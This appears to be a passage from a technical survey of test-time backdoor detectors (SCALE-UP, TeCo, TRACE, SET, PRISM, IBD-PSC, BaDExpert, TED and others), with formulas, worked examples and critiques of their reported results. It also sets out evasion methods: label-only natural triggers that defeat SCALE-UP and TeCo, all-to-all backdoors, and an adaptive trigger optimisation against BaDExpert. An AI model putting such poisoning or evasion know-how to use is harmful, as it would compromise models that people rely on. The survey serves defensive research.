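The theorem states that as $N_p$ approaches $N_b$, the model assigns the target label to $n\cdot x'$ for every factor $n\ge 1$. With equal numbers, $\phi_t$ is at least one half whenever the brightened trigger sample has at least as much total similarity to the poisoned samples as to the clean ones. The proof pairs each poisoned sample with the clean image it came from, so the two differ only in the trigger's pixels. Take one such pixel, with value $t$ in the trigger and $x_i$ in the clean image, and write $\delta=t-x_i$. The brightened input has the value $nt$ there, and

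$$(nt-x_i)^2-(nt-t)^2=\delta^2+2(n-1)\,\delta t$$

A positive result means the brightened input is closer to the poisoned sample. The first term is never negative, and the proof assumes that the second averages about zero.

That is a strong assumption. It is harmless for a white trigger, where $t=1$ and $\delta$ can't be negative. But for a dim grey trigger with $t=0.3$ on a background of 0.5, $\delta$ is −0.2. At $n=11$ the first term is 0.04 and the second is −1.2, so the brightened input lies closer to the clean image. The theorem also ignores the capping of pixel values at 1, and its formula for the trigger covers patches and blended patterns but not warps.

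Equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples mean a poisoning rate of 50%, but the experiments used 5% to 10%. At 10%, there are nine clean samples for each poisoned one, so the same argument works only if the poisoned samples are on average nine times as similar to the input. Guo and colleagues interpret the condition more loosely, to mean that the network must overfit its poisoned samples. They expect the detector to do worse when an attack has a low success rate, but in one test with a poisoning rate of 0.4% and a success rate below 70%, the AUROC was still above 0.95 on the trigger samples that worked and above 0.8 on all trigger samples. They also warn that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and the GTSRB traffic signs, probably because networks overfit the clean images there too.

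### Comparing fifteen kinds of damage

TeCo, the hard-label detector from Liu and colleagues, damages the image in many ways. The researchers first applied 15 standard corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, to whole test sets at five severity levels, and tested models with five different backdoors on the damaged images. Accuracy on clean images declined at a similar pace under most corruptions, while the ASR barely changed under some and collapsed under others.

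TeCo tests a single image by applying each of 15 corruptions separately, raising the severity from 1 to 5 until the predicted label changes. For each corruption, it records the severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers, and TeCo flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a clean image of a frog loses its label at severities 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 under five corruptions. The mean is 3.4, the squared deviations add up to 1.2, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.2/5}=0.49$. A marked image of a frog might lose the label "airplane" at severity 1 under the first corruption and severity 2 under the fourth, and keep it under the other three. If 6 is recorded when the label never changes, the values are 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{24.8/5}=2.23$. With a threshold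 of 1, TeCo flags the marked image and accepts the clean one.

TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943 over five datasets, seven attacks and four network architectures. Averaging the published results for its competitors in the same way gives about 0.69 for STRIP and 0.85 for the frequency-based FreqDetector. TeCo's advantage is mostly that its scores vary less. FreqDetector did better against BadNets on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.989 to TeCo's 0.911, but it fell to about 0.5 against WaNet on several models where TeCo stayed above 0.9. TeCo's lowest score was 0.682, against BadNets on a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

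TeCo needs 15 × 5 = 75 extra model calls for an image that keeps its label throughout, against five for SCALE-UP. Most images need fewer because the search stops at the first change of label. In the example with five corruptions, the clean frog takes 17 calls and the marked one 18. Liu and colleagues say TeCo's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs.

### Too stable or unevenly stable

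SCALE-UP and TeCo seem to contradict each other, because SCALE-UP flags predictions that survive too many changes to the input, while TeCo accepts any prediction that survives every corruption. An image that keeps its label under all 15 of TeCo's corruptions gets a six for each one, so the standard deviation is zero, the least suspicious score possible.

SCALE-UP applies one alteration, which leaves many triggers working, whereas TeCo applies 15, some of which destroy the trigger while others hardly affect it. A model can recognise a frog by its legs, eyes, outline and colour, which most corruptions weaken gradually. The backdoor's shortcut depends on much less of the image, so a given corruption either disables it or leaves it working. The same triggered image can therefore be unusually stable when brightened but unevenly stable across different corruptions. In the worked example, the marked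 frog has both the higher average severity and the larger spread.

If this account is right, the two detectors should fail on different attacks. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, ran both on CIFAR-10 and reported the ASR that remained after each defence:

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | SCALE-UP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 87.9% | 0.2% | 26.4% |
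| Blended | faint pattern over the whole image | 99.4% | 97.5% | 0.8% |
| SIG | faint wave pattern over the whole image | 93.9% | 79.3% | 6.2% |
| Input-aware | separate pattern for each image | 95.0% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 94.1% | 89.2% | 99.0% |

Brightening leaves a strong patch in place but pushes a faint pattern into saturation, where the pixels with and without it look the same. The first three rows fit this explanation, but ISSBA fits less well. Its trigger is faint noise, which brightening should also wipe out, yet SCALE-UP reduced the attack's ASR to zero. This may be because, as suggested above, the model labels overexposed images with the target class anyway.

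The WaNet results are harder to explain, because both detectors had an AUROC above 0.91 against it in their designers' CIFAR-10 tests. The choice of threshold may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues also poisoned 5% of the training data for this attack, half as much as Liu and colleagues did. The 99.0% for TeCo is odd, because a filter can't raise an attack's success rate unless the rate covers only the inputs that the filter accepted. The filters also lowered average accuracy on clean images, from 92.0% to 83.7% with SCALE-UP and to 86.3% with TeCo.

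### Changing the background and the foreground

An object detector, such as the one in a driver-assistance system, returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A backdoor can make the detector report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or do both at once, so that it labels a pedestrian as something else. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted SCALE-UP and TeCo to this task and found them close to useless. For one detector tested on COCO photographs, TeCo's average AUROC was 0.578 and SCALE-UP's was slightly below 0.5. They attribute the poor results to altering all pixels alike, even though most of a scene is background.

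TRACE has a separate check for each kind of attack. The first is for triggers that make the model detect objects that aren't there. TRACE blends the image faintly with 30 different background pictures and records the model's confidence in every detected object in each blend. Confidence in an ordinary object depends on its surroundings. For example, confidence in a car on a road falls when the road starts to look like sky, but a trigger that produces a false "person" detection keeps producing it when the background changes. TRACE computes the variance of each object's confidence across the blends and uses the lowest variance in the image as the background score $V_b$, so a low score suggests that a trigger is present.

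A vanished object has no confidence to measure, so the second check adds something to the scene. TRACE pastes small pictures of a stop sign at random positions, in 50 rounds, and records how well the model detects them. On a clean image the model finds the sign almost anywhere. Near a trigger that suppresses detections the sign's confidence collapses, and it recovers when the sign covers the trigger. The variance over positions, which also counts new objects that appear when the sign hides the trigger, gives the foreground score $V_f$. This time a high score is suspicious. The two combine as

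$$\mathrm{TRACE}(x)=\sigma(V_f)-\sigma(V_b),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

and TRACE flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold, for which Zhang and colleagues suggest zero when no data are available. Since $\sigma$ preserves order, a threshold of zero simply means flagging images with more variance in the foreground check than in the background check.

TRACE had an average AUROC of 0.897 over seven attacks and several datasets and detectors. It takes about 80 model calls per image and needs the model's confidence scores as well as its labels. It shows that one method can treat both unusual stability and unusual instability as signs of a backdoor, as long as each is tied to its own alteration of the input.

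Zhang and colleagues noticed that objects with a uniform shape and colour, such as stop signs, behave like triggers, since the model recognises them with high confidence against any background. The first check on its own would therefore flag every stop sign. Because stability alone did not separate triggers from ordinary content here, TRACE also compares each suspiciously stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores it if the two look alike.

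### Scaling the attention to a prompt

A text-to-image model doesn't output a label whose stability a detector could check. It starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt. A backdoor makes it draw the attacker's content when the prompt contains the trigger. A detector can instead alter the prompt and compare the resulting pictures, as UFID does. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that UFID's AUROC was 0.999 against one attack but 0.137 against another, which means that it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones in the second case.

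Li and colleagues' own detector, SET, takes the multiplication from SCALE-UP but applies it inside the model, so the defender needs white-box access. The words of the prompt influence the picture through cross-attention. At each step the model computes a matrix $S$ of scores that say how relevant each word is to each region of the picture. The softmax function turns the scores for a region into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the words' value vectors $V$. SET multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$:

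$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

A factor below 1 spreads the weights more evenly over the words, and a factor above 1 concentrates them on the highest-scoring word. SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. For each factor, it records the mean squared difference between $R^{\lambda}$ and the unscaled output at selected layers and in the first five steps. A small network compresses these differences into a point $z(x)$.

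The defender trains that network on about 1,000 clean prompts so that their points lie close to a fixed centre $c$. Training also sets a radius $R$ (a number, unrelated to the attention output above) by minimising

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ \|z(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of clean prompts. The first term keeps the sphere small, the second penalises clean prompts that fall outside it, and $\nu$ controls how many may do so. SET flags any prompt whose squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$.

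STRIP and SCALE-UP both rely on trigger samples being more stable than clean ones, but Li and colleagues found that trigger samples are less stable in some attacks. Measuring a prompt's distance from the clean centre avoids this problem, because a distant prompt is suspicious whichever way it deviates.

Li and colleagues also prove that near $\lambda=1$ the average difference grows like $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ is one coefficient for clean prompts and another for trigger prompts. The two groups therefore separate if the coefficients differ. The proof doesn't show that they differ, and SET uses values of $\lambda$ far from 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

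SET's average AUROC over five attacks was 0.951, compared with 0.860 for the next best detector. It showed a familiar weakness against one attack, IBA, which uses the syntax of a natural sentence as its trigger. SET's AUROC against IBA was 0.929, but its accuracy at the learned radius was only 64.9%, when guessing would give 50%, so the radius was badly placed. The method also seems sensitive to the number of clean prompts, as its average AUROC dropped to 0.445 when Li and colleagues used 1,200 instead of 1,000.

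### Triggers made of ordinary content

Every check so far depends on the trigger reacting to disturbance differently from the rest of the image. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can choose a trigger for which this isn't true. For example, an attacker could relabel the training photographs of animals in snow as "airplane" without altering a pixel. The trigger is then the snow, which is part of the scene and blurs, darkens and fades as the animal does, so a test that disturbs the image has no artificial mark to expose.

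*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) turns this into a practical attack, GCB. A generative network searches the training images for naturally occurring features that would make good triggers, and the attacker then changes only labels. The model's clean accuracy drops by less than one percentage point. When Xu and colleagues tested GCB on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 100% without a defence, and it stayed at 100% with either SCALE-UP or TeCo.

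That is as clear a failure as these methods have. But Xu and colleagues also claim that SCALE-UP fails completely against FLIP, a second attack that changes only labels. Their own results contradict this, since SCALE-UP cut FLIP's ASR from 99.2% to 0.1%. TeCo cut it to 50.0%. An attack that poisons only labels does not necessarily use a robust natural feature as its trigger. The evidence against the two detectors therefore comes only from GCB.

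Results from object detection show that a natural trigger can leave a trace, at least when it is a combination of objects. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack called CIB, whose trigger is two ordinary things appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. TRACE's AUROC against it ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, lower than its average but well above chance. SCALE-UP's was between 0.28 and 0.37, so brightening did affect the two groups differently, with the trigger images less stable than the clean ones. SET's ranking of IBA prompts suggests the same for text. None of these results would give a defender a low false alarm rate, and the stop signs present the opposite problem, because they are ordinary objects that are as stable as a trigger.

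Xu and colleagues' system, PRISM, checks the suspect model's prediction against a second model instead of querying the suspect model again. The second is a vision-language model, trained on captioned images, that scores how well an image matches each class name. If the suspect model predicts "airplane" but the image scores much higher for "frog", PRISM replaces the prediction. It sets the score gap required for a replacement separately for each class and updates it as inputs arrive. PRISM reduced GCB's ASR to 4.4% and FLIP's to 1.1%, while average clean accuracy rose slightly.

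The second model has to be trustworthy and reasonably accurate on the task. On GTSRB, the second model's accuracy was 25%, and PRISM lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to six percentage points, depending on the attack. Printing the target class's name on the images raised the attack success rate to 15.6%. The rate was 100% when an attacker had planted the same trigger with the same target in both models.

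Xu and colleagues exclude from PRISM's scope triggers that add features of the target class, such as parts of a dog to make the model answer "dog". In their view, such a change isn't a backdoor because it alters what the image really shows. This definition is defensible, but it leaves out the natural triggers that would be hardest for PRISM, those for which the second model would also output the attacker's target class.

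## Checking whether a prediction survives changes to the model

A defender with white-box access can alter the network instead of the image. Hou and colleagues got this idea from a weakness of SCALE-UP, the detector that multiplies pixel values. Multiplication doesn't change black or white pixels, so a clean image made mostly of them keeps its label and looks suspicious. SCALE-UP can also miss an image that contains a trigger. If the trigger is a white square and brightening turns the area around it white, the square disappears and the prediction changes. Network parameters aren't capped at a maximum value the way pixels are.

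### Multiplying the batch normalisation parameters

Their detector, IBD-PSC, alters the network's batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each value $a$ from the preceding convolution, brings it to a standard scale, and then applies two parameters learned in training, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $a$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images, but in the finished network they stay fixed. Multiplying both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 multiplies $b$ by 1.5. The next layer uses the mean and variance it stored for values of the usual size, so it doesn't undo the increase. Altering several layers in a row compounds it.

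Hou and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 20 batch normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They altered the last of these layers, then the last two, and so on, and tracked the average confidence in the original label. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for images with and without the trigger. They also tested networks with three backdoors: BadNets, WaNet and BATT, whose trigger is a rotation of the image by 16 degrees. In all three, confidence fell for clean images but barely changed for images with the trigger.

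To set up the detector, the defender needs about 100 labeled clean images. The defender multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last $k$ layers, starting with $k=1$, and raises $k$ until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images. On one backdoored CIFAR-10 model this happened at $k=10$. The defender then makes five altered networks, with the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers changed. Hou and colleagues work backwards from the last layer because earlier research suggested that triggers show up mainly in later layers.

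The unaltered network first gives the input $x$ a label $y'$. The score is the average confidence of the five altered networks in that label:

$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\hat F_{k+i}(x)_{y'}$$

where $\hat F_j$ is the network with its last $j$ layers altered. (The published formula has inconsistent indices, but the description in words is clear.) IBD-PSC flags the input if the score exceeds 0.9.

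In an example from the paper, three successive confidences are 0.60, 0.45 and 0 for a clean image, averaging 0.35, and 1, 0.99 and 1 for a trigger sample, averaging 0.997. With a threshold of 0.9, even if four of the five altered networks are completely confident, the fifth must give the label a probability above 0.5 for the detector to flag the input. A clean image therefore passes as long as one alteration clearly changes its prediction.

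### A theorem about large features

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about altering a single layer. They prove that multiplying that layer's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can make the feature vector $b$ arbitrarily long, and that once its length exceeds some constant $M$, the backdoored network gives any image the target label. The network would then change the label of a clean frog image to "airplane", while a frog image with the trigger would keep the "airplane" label it already had.

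The proof assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that the network picks the class that makes a feature vector most likely. A small trigger has to push almost any image into the target class. Under the Gaussian assumption, this is possible only if the target class has a larger variance than every other class. Far from all the class means, the Gaussian with the largest variance has the highest density, so the network assigns feature vectors with very large norms to the target class.

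For example, suppose a single feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for frogs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for airplanes, the target class. A frog with a feature value of 3 has a density of 0.40 under the frog distribution and 0.06 under the airplane one, so the label is "frog". If the defender triples the value to 9, both densities become tiny, but the airplane density is now about 1,300 times the frog density.

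Some of the assumptions don't fit the attacks in the experiments. The proof requires a trigger whose norm is far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hou and colleagues say that BadNets meets this condition because its trigger is sparse. But a 3 by 3 pixel square covers 27 colour values, and if it changes each by 0.5, its norm is $0.5\sqrt{27}$, or about 2.6.

A bigger problem is that real networks don't classify by Gaussian density, and the paper's measurements contradict the theorem in some cases. Hou and colleagues multiplied the parameters of one layer at a time by factors of up to 100,000 and counted how many clean images received the target label. In ten of twelve combinations of layer and attack, more than 94% did. But the share was only 29% for layer 15 of the BadNets model and 0.4% for the first layer of a model attacked with Adap-Patch. Hou and colleagues say that a single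 layer may need an unreasonably large factor, but that doesn't explain these two cases, because the shares had stopped rising. The BadNets share was 28.9% at a factor of 1,000 and 29.0% at 100,000.

The plateau is expected in this type of network because the later layers consist mostly of linear operations and a function that sets negative values to zero. Once the features are very large, the constants in those layers hardly matter. Multiplying the features by another ten then multiplies every class's score by about ten, so the class with the highest score stays the same. Each image therefore settles on some label, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that this label is the target.

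The theorem also implies that clean images of the target class should wrongly set off the detector, because if long feature vectors always go to "airplane", genuine airplanes should keep that label. When Hou and colleagues examined 30 such images, the altered networks instead moved their confidence to another class, usually one that is hard to classify, such as "cat", which the researchers call unexpected. This helps the detector, but it means that the theorem can't be the main reason why IBD-PSC works. The WaNet model is closer to the theorem's prediction, since most clean target-class images did set off the detector there.

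### Results and costs of IBD-PSC

The main tests used ResNet-18, a 10% poisoning rate and the same settings throughout. Over seven attacks, Hou and colleagues report these averages:

| Dataset | AUROC | F1 | AUROC of TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 0.858 |
| GTSRB | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet subset, 200 classes | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.908 |

The paper overstates the lead over SCALE-UP. It gives SCALE-UP's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 0.731, but the seven individual results average 0.874.

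Hou and colleagues tested the other six of their thirteen attacks in a separate comparison. IBD-PSC's average AUROC there was 0.978, which brings its average over all thirteen to about 0.985. Its lowest AUROC was 0.939, against NARCISSUS, an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct. TeCo did slightly better than IBD-PSC against two of the six. IBD-PSC's AUROC was at least 0.937 when tested against four of the attacks on two other convolutional architectures. *TED++* (2025), which presents a newer detector, names IBD-PSC as one of the two most effective defences.

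A cautious owner may also run the filter on a network that has no backdoor. In tests on five clean networks per dataset, IBD-PSC flagged 2% to 3% of CIFAR-10 images, about 6% of GTSRB images and less than 0.4% of images from the ImageNet subset. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on GTSRB to overfitting, which also affects SCALE-UP on that dataset.

The classes in these datasets are much closer in size than those in medical data, where healthy cases can outnumber cancers a thousand to one. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one dominant class, which was also the attacker's target. SCALE-UP flagged 17.5% of clean samples when that class was twice as common as each of the others, and 84.3% when it was 100 times as common. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the dominant class distorting statistics and thresholds. IBD-PSC may have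 the same problem, because it chooses $k$ from the overall error on its clean images and uses one threshold for all classes.

Hou and colleagues estimate that the method's memory use multiplied by its running time is five times that of the network alone, or six times counting the original network's own pass. They report almost no delay, assuming that the altered networks run in parallel on separate machines. The method needs little extra disk space, because the defender can store one copy of the network and recreate the others by multiplication.

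A more basic restriction is that the network must have batch normalisation layers. Most transformers use layer normalisation instead, which recomputes the mean and variance for each input and so removes most of a uniform increase in scale. Other detectors use attention instead. In SET, the detector for text-to-image models, Li and colleagues found that multiplying the attention scores before the softmax worked better than enlarging the output afterwards. *DetectViT* (2026) compares the attention heads of a vision transformer with one another during a normal run, without altering the network.

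### Making the model forget its normal task

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) alters the model by briefly training it on wrong labels. The defender copies the suspect network and takes a small set of clean images, 2,000 by default on CIFAR-10. The defender relabels each image as the next class in the list, so a frog is labelled "horse", and then trains the copy on these images once with a small learning rate.

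The copy loses much of its normal ability, but the backdoor survives. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by around 50 percentage points while the attack success rate hardly changed. The learning rate has to be small, because a rate ten times higher erased both the normal ability and the backdoor. Xie and colleagues call the copy a "backdoor expert". They offer only an intuitive explanation for the result, based on earlier theory for simple linear models, in which clean samples are forgotten faster than poisoned ones. It probably helps that none of the mislabelled images carries a trigger, so the extra training contradicts what the network learned about frogs but not the link it learned between the white square and "airplane".

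In the simplest version of the detector, the defender rejects an input when both networks give it the same label. Both networks label a frog with the trigger "airplane", while the original network labels a clean frog "frog" and the expert ideally labels it something else. But the expert still classifies about 40% of clean images correctly, so this rule would reject a large share of clean inputs.

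BaDExpert therefore uses confidences and adds a third network, which the defender trains on the same clean images with their correct labels and a high learning rate. This auxiliary network keeps most of the normal ability but loses much of the backdoor. If $\tilde y$ is the original network's label for $x$, the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Conf}_{\text{auxiliary}}(\tilde y\mid x)}{\mathrm{Conf}_{\text{expert}}(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

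and a low value is suspicious. For a clean frog, the auxiliary network might give "frog" a probability of 0.90 and the expert 0.15, for a score of 6. For a frog with the trigger, they might give "airplane" 0.10 and 0.98, for a score of 0.1.

This ratio would be the best possible test if each confidence were a true likelihood, one for clean inputs and the other for trigger samples. Real confidences aren't true likelihoods, so Xie and colleagues adjusted the formula to fit the pattern they observed. They illustrate that pattern with WaNet trigger samples, which a defender wouldn't have, so their result for that attack may be slightly better than a defender would get.

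The average AUROC was 0.990 over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.835 for SCALE-UP, and rounded to 1.000 over seven attacks on GTSRB. At a fixed false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, rejecting the flagged inputs cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The highest remaining success rate was 16.3%, for the input-aware attack. These tests were fairly hard because most of the data-poisoning attacks altered only 0.3% of the training images.

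Because BaDExpert changes a model through ordinary training, it doesn't depend on batch normalisation. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, it detected two backdoors in a vision transformer with an AUROC that rounded to 1.000. But it needs more clean data than IBD-PSC. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.992 with 2,000 clean images, 0.912 with 200 and 0.729 with 100. SCALE-UP did better than BaDExpert at 100 images. Much of this sensitivity comes from the auxiliary network, which on its own scored above 0.95 with more than 1,000 images but below 0.90 with fewer, while the expert alone stayed near 0.95. Hou and colleagues didn't compare IBD-PSC with BaDExpert, so it's unclear which is better.

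### Backdoors that depend on the normal task

Both methods assume that a backdoor works more or less independently of the rest of the image. This assumption fails for all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger changes each image's predicted class to the next one, so a frog with the trigger is classified as a horse and a horse with the trigger as a ship. The network has to recognise the frog to produce the label the attacker wants.

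Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, tested six defences, including IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP, against white-square backdoors with one, two, five, eight and ten target classes. With one target class, every defence cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less. With more, no defence was reliable, and the success rate stayed above 70% in half of the settings. Wang and colleagues used IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP to pick out poisoned samples and then trained the network to unlearn them, so the figures don't directly measure how many trigger samples a filter would catch. IBD-PSC's failure still makes sense. If the attacker's answer for a frog image depends on recognising the frog, a change to the model that disrupts that recognition should disrupt the answer too. IBD-PSC's theorem also doesn't apply, since ten target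 classes can't all have the largest variance.

However, a backdoor with several target classes is harder for the network to learn. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the single-target attack succeeded 87.8% of the time, but the version with ten target classes succeeded only 43.8% of the time.

BaDExpert should have the same difficulty, since an expert that no longer recognises frogs can't relabel them as horses. Xie and colleagues tested it on an all-to-all attack with a success rate of 89.1%, and the AUROC was still 0.955. The auxiliary network may explain part of this, because training on correct labels can weaken the backdoor whether or not the backdoor depends on the normal task. Xie and colleagues also tested "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that happen to fool a network trained only on clean data. The expert's clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 44.8% while the pattern still worked 95.3%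 of the time, and the AUROC was 0.923. Three attacks whose poisoned data tie the trigger to normal features were easier to detect, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 0.996.

The most damaging test left the backdoored network as it was and changed only the trigger. An attacker who knows the defence can build an expert in the same way as the defender, and then search for a new trigger that activates the original network but not the expert. Xie and colleagues wrote the altered image as $x^*=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the new pattern, $m$ sets its opacity at each pixel and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They then minimised

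$$\mathcal{J}(M(x^*),y_t)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Conf}_{\text{expert}}(y_t\mid x^*)+\lambda_2\,\|m\|_1$$

where $M$ is the original network. The first term makes the attack succeed, the second lowers the expert's confidence in the target label, and the third keeps the trigger small or faint.

The AUROC of 0.870 in the main results for this attack is an average over eight choices of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on a BadNets model. But an attacker can pick the best of the eight, which gave an AUROC of 0.572 and an attack success rate of 94.5%. On a Blended model, the average AUROC was 0.576 and the lowest was 0.364, with a success rate of 96.7%.

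Xie and colleagues argue that the attacker gives up either success or stealth, since the most evasive triggers have the largest masks. This is right for BadNets, where the opacities in the mask add up to about 60 pixels, compared with 9 for the original square. But for Blended, the evasive trigger is smaller than the original by this measure. The original covers all 1,024 pixels at 20% opacity, which adds up to about 205, while the mask that reached 0.364 adds up to 59.

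## Following an input's activations from layer to layer

The detectors described so far disturb an image or a network and observe the output. A defender with white-box access can also run the unaltered network once and read each layer's activations. In the early layers, which respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, an image of a frog with a white square in the corner produces almost the same activations as the image without the square. In the last layers, its activations have to resemble those of airplanes, because the network labels it "airplane". Somewhere in between, its activations move from the neighbourhood of one class to that of another, whereas those of a clean airplane image should stay near those of other airplanes throughout.

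### Clustering the activations of one layer

Early work on activations examined a single layer to screen training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. The defender then groups the images by label, reduces each image's activations to ten numbers, and splits each group in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. In a poisoned "airplane" class, one cluster should contain the real airplanes and the other the marked frogs.

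K-means also splits a clean class into two clusters, so the defender must still decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and have it label the removed images. If those images are marked frogs, the new network mostly labels them "frog". Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less computation but is less reliable. Clean classes often split roughly in half, but one clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, close to the 29 to 71 split of a poisoned class of traffic signs.

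On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues also found that using the last hidden layer alone worked better than using several layers together, and suspected that early layers only add noise.

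Unusually, this method needs no trusted clean images. But it does need the training set and many trigger samples at once, because a single live input can't form a cluster. It is still used to screen data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies it to the training data of models that write code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it as one of two filters in a defence for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model.

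### Counting label switches between layers

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed single inputs through several layers. They borrowed the method from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. At each layer, a classifier labels the input by a vote among the five clean images with the most similar activations. The defender counts how often the label changes from one layer to the next.

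Some clean images switch labels too, so the method first measures how common this is. Let $p_i$ be the share of clean samples whose label changes between layers $i-1$ and $i$. The published score simplifies to

$$LL(x)=\sum_i \begin{cases}\log p_i & \text{if the label of } x \text{ switches at layer } i\\ \log(1-p_i) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

and a low value is suspicious. If only 2% of clean samples switch at some layer, a switch there adds −3.9 to the score, while staying put adds −0.02. One switch at a layer where clean images hardly ever switch can therefore be enough to flag an input.

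The score based on label switches had an AUROC between 0.949 and 0.999 on four backdoored models, all with fixed triggers. Jin and colleagues compared it with a score that measures how crowded the input's surroundings are in the last hidden layer. That single-layer score did better on three of the models, at 0.993 or above. On the fourth, a face recognition model with a watermark across the whole picture as its trigger, it fell to 0.709, while the label-switch score reached 0.957. Following the layers was more dependable, at least on this small sample. The layer-by-layer method took about 6 milliseconds per image on a small digit classifier, which needed 1.5 milliseconds to classify the image, and about 50 milliseconds on the face models.

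### TED: the rank of the nearest neighbour

A label switch is a coarse measurement because it ignores how close the vote was and how far away the predicted class was before the switch. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a rank. The paper's detector, TED, is "topological" in that it uses only the order of an input's neighbours and ignores the distances themselves.

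The defender collects $m$ clean labelled images from each of $c$ classes and stores their activations at every layer. When an input $x$ arrives, the network gives it a label $\hat y$. At each layer $l$, the defender sorts all $c\times m$ reference images by the distance between their activations and those of $x$. If $v_{(1)}$ is the closest image, $v_{(2)}$ the next and so on, and $y(v)$ is the true label of $v$, TED records

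$$K_l(x)=\min\{k : y(v_{(k)})=\hat y\}$$

$K_l$ is the rank, at layer $l$, of the nearest reference image from the predicted class. The list $[K_1,\dots,K_N]$ over all $N$ layers is the feature vector that describes the input's path. It uses ranks because raw distances aren't comparable across layers, as one layer may compute 65,000 values per image and another 8,000.

Suppose a network has five layers and the defender holds 20 reference images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 200 in all. Both inputs below receive the label "airplane":

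| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Frog with the trigger | 22 | 35 | 41 | 8 | 1 |

At the third layer, 40 reference images, perhaps all 20 frogs and 20 other animals, lie closer to the marked frog than the nearest airplane does. By the last layer, its nearest neighbour is an airplane, and a detector that used only that layer could not tell the two inputs apart. Jin and colleagues' method would detect a single switch, between the fourth and fifth layers, because none of the marked frog's five nearest neighbours is an airplane before the fifth layer.

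If the 200 images were in random order, the first of the 20 airplanes would appear on average at position 201/21, or about 9.6. The clean airplane's rank of 6 at the first layer is only slightly better than chance, as expected where the network has hardly begun to separate the classes. The marked frog's rank of 41 is far worse than chance, because by then the network has grouped it with the animals.

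In TED, the defender identifies unusual lists with an outlier detector fitted to the lists of clean reference images. The defender computes each of these lists with the image left out of its own ranking. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the clean lists normally vary, and gives a high score to a list that departs from this pattern. The defender sets the score threshold so that a chosen share of the clean lists, 5% by default, exceeds it.

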